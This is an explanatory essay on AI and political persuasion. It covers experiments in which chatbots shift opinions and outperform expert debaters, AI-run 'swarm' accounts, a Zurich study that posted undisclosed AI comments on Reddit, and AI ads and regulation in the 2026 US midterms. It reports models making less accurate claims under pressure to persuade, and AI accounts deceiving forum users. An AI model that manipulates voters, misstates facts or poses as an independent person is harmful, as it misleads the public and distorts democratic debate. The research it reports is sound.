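Researchers have good evidence that a conversation with an AI model can shift political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. Opinions moved 8.3 points further than in a control group when researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points further when they told it to supply facts and evidence.

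Conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Pushing the models to use facts also made them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

David Rand, who worked on that study, and other colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of candidates in a paper that *Nature* published the same month. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and paired each with a chatbot that argued for Trump or Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point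 scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland the shift was roughly 10 points. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, probably because someone can like an opponent slightly more and still prefer their own candidate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026, reports experiments testing whether people could persuade as well as AI models. Both argued for the same policies in text chats. Randomly chosen online workers could win £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

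| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. Its advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate claims.

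A messaging service could in principle slow AI accounts to human speed. That would remove their advantage over an elite debater in a single chat, but a campaign could still run a thousand AI chats at once, more than any campaign could staff with elite debaters.

### From an opinion to a vote

None of these experiments measured votes in an election, and much of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debate experiments again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the chat. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A chat in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one in the spring.

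Changes in opinion also do not reliably predict changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign.

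The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. In an election, AI could therefore be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents. But voting can take more effort than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

Getting voters' attention is probably the biggest obstacle. Participants in these studies were paid, and the chats in the debate experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. In an invented example, if a campaign invited a million voters to chat, 2 per cent accepted, and 2 per cent of those switched sides, it would convert 400 people and change the margin by 800 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

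Voters who ask a chatbot their own questions are easier to reach. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey of American voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look up a race, and twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. Groups on the left and right now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them. Whoever trains a popular model has even more influence, because a small slant in its answers could reach millions of people without any campaign paying for their attention.

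### One operator, many voices

A campaign can also use AI to make an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in different words, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. If one operator controls 30 of the 40 accounts complaining about a mayor on a town forum, a reader may wrongly conclude that the town as a whole is unhappy with the mayor.

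Schroeder and colleagues say much of the harm depends on how platforms and governments respond. Earlier campaigns give reason not to assume the effect will be large. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But people ran those accounts, and AI could make such an operation cheaper and harder to recognise. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, finds that the components already exist but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

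Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that undisclosed AI accounts can blend into a real forum. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they used such accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. The experiment does not show that such accounts could swing an election. It caused an outcry because the users had never agreed to take part.

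Platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, without judging whether their posts are true. But members of a church or trade union may post the same message on the same evening, so a strict detector would silence some real people. Swarms can also learn to vary their timing.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and outside groups spent an estimated $187 million or more on AI-generated advertisements before the US elections of 3 November 2026, up from about $50,000 in 2024. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, takes these estimates from the Wesleyan Media Project. The project tracks political advertising and found close to 300 such ads. Two Democrats depicted in AI-generated videos won their elections. One realistic video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards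 that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, who ran in Texas, defacing a Bible.

More than 90 per cent of the money for the AI-generated ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Strategists told reporters that the ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone. They may be right, but the election results can't prove it, because polls had already predicted a strong Democratic year and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. To find out, a campaign would have to show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

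The Wesleyan researchers also think their estimates are too low because AI is hard to detect. The ads they missed were probably the most realistic, so the public has been judging AI advertising largely by its least realistic examples. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 voters would be unable to tell the difference.

Foreign campaigns seem to have struggled to reach voters. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly within their own circles. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count, though attempts are sometimes discovered much later. This fits Tuquero's account of 2024, when the most successful false stories relied on old methods, such as real pictures taken out of context.

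### Rules in place of a ban

Since nobody can disconnect public debate, governments and companies have tried to regulate particular uses of AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The ruling is easier to apply than most rules on deepfakes because officials only have to decide whether the voice is artificial and whether the person agreed to the call, not whether the message is deceptive.

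Many governments require disclosure. KPBS counts about 30 American states with laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, up from the 16 states that Tuquero reported had acted on AI in elections in 2024. Not all of the roughly 30 states require a disclaimer. Labels identify AI content but may not make people harder to persuade. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that an AI would try to change their minds, and many still shifted their views.

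Since October 2025 the European Union has required political ads to state who paid for them. Advertisers who target particular groups must also disclose whether they used AI to do so. The EU bans targeting based on sensitive data such as religion. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

AI developers have set their own limits. OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services in 2024, and that January it suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Such a ban covers only the company's products, and the company can change it. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its general ban on campaign material but kept its prohibitions on deception and voter targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as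 persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so someone with a good computer could avoid the developers' rules.

In the United States, the right to free speech limits what lawmakers can ban. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects some deliberate lies, including a man's false claim to have won a military medal. In 2024 California passed one law banning deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to block or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban because it violated free speech, and the platform law because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A general ban on AI in political messages would be much broader than either law and would almost certainly fail in an American court.

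### What a ban would take away

A ban would also remove many defences against manipulation. E-mail services use learning systems to recognise spam, and platforms use them to find fake accounts and threats among more posts than people could read. Fixed rules can block known phrases and addresses, but a spammer with a language model can reword a message thousands of times. If a platform gave up learning systems while its attackers kept them, it would probably have more fake accounts.

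Some people need these systems to take part in politics. Deaf voters use automatic captions, and voters who speak little English can read translated leaflets. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose disease had damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI copy of her own voice. Her speech used much the same technology as the fake Biden calls, so a law against cloned voices needs an exception for people who consent to the copy. But a copy made with consent may still mislead listeners. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, used an AI copy of his voice to call residents in languages he doesn't speak, and critics complained that the calls gave the impression that he did.

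Small campaigns would lose most from a ban on all learning systems. A Senate candidate can hire translators, designers and a film crew, but a school board candidate may have a budget of $3,000 and two volunteers, who would have to translate leaflets themselves under such a ban. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, although richer rivals can also buy more computing power and reach more people. A law that only prohibited attributing false statements to opponents would do the school board candidate little harm.
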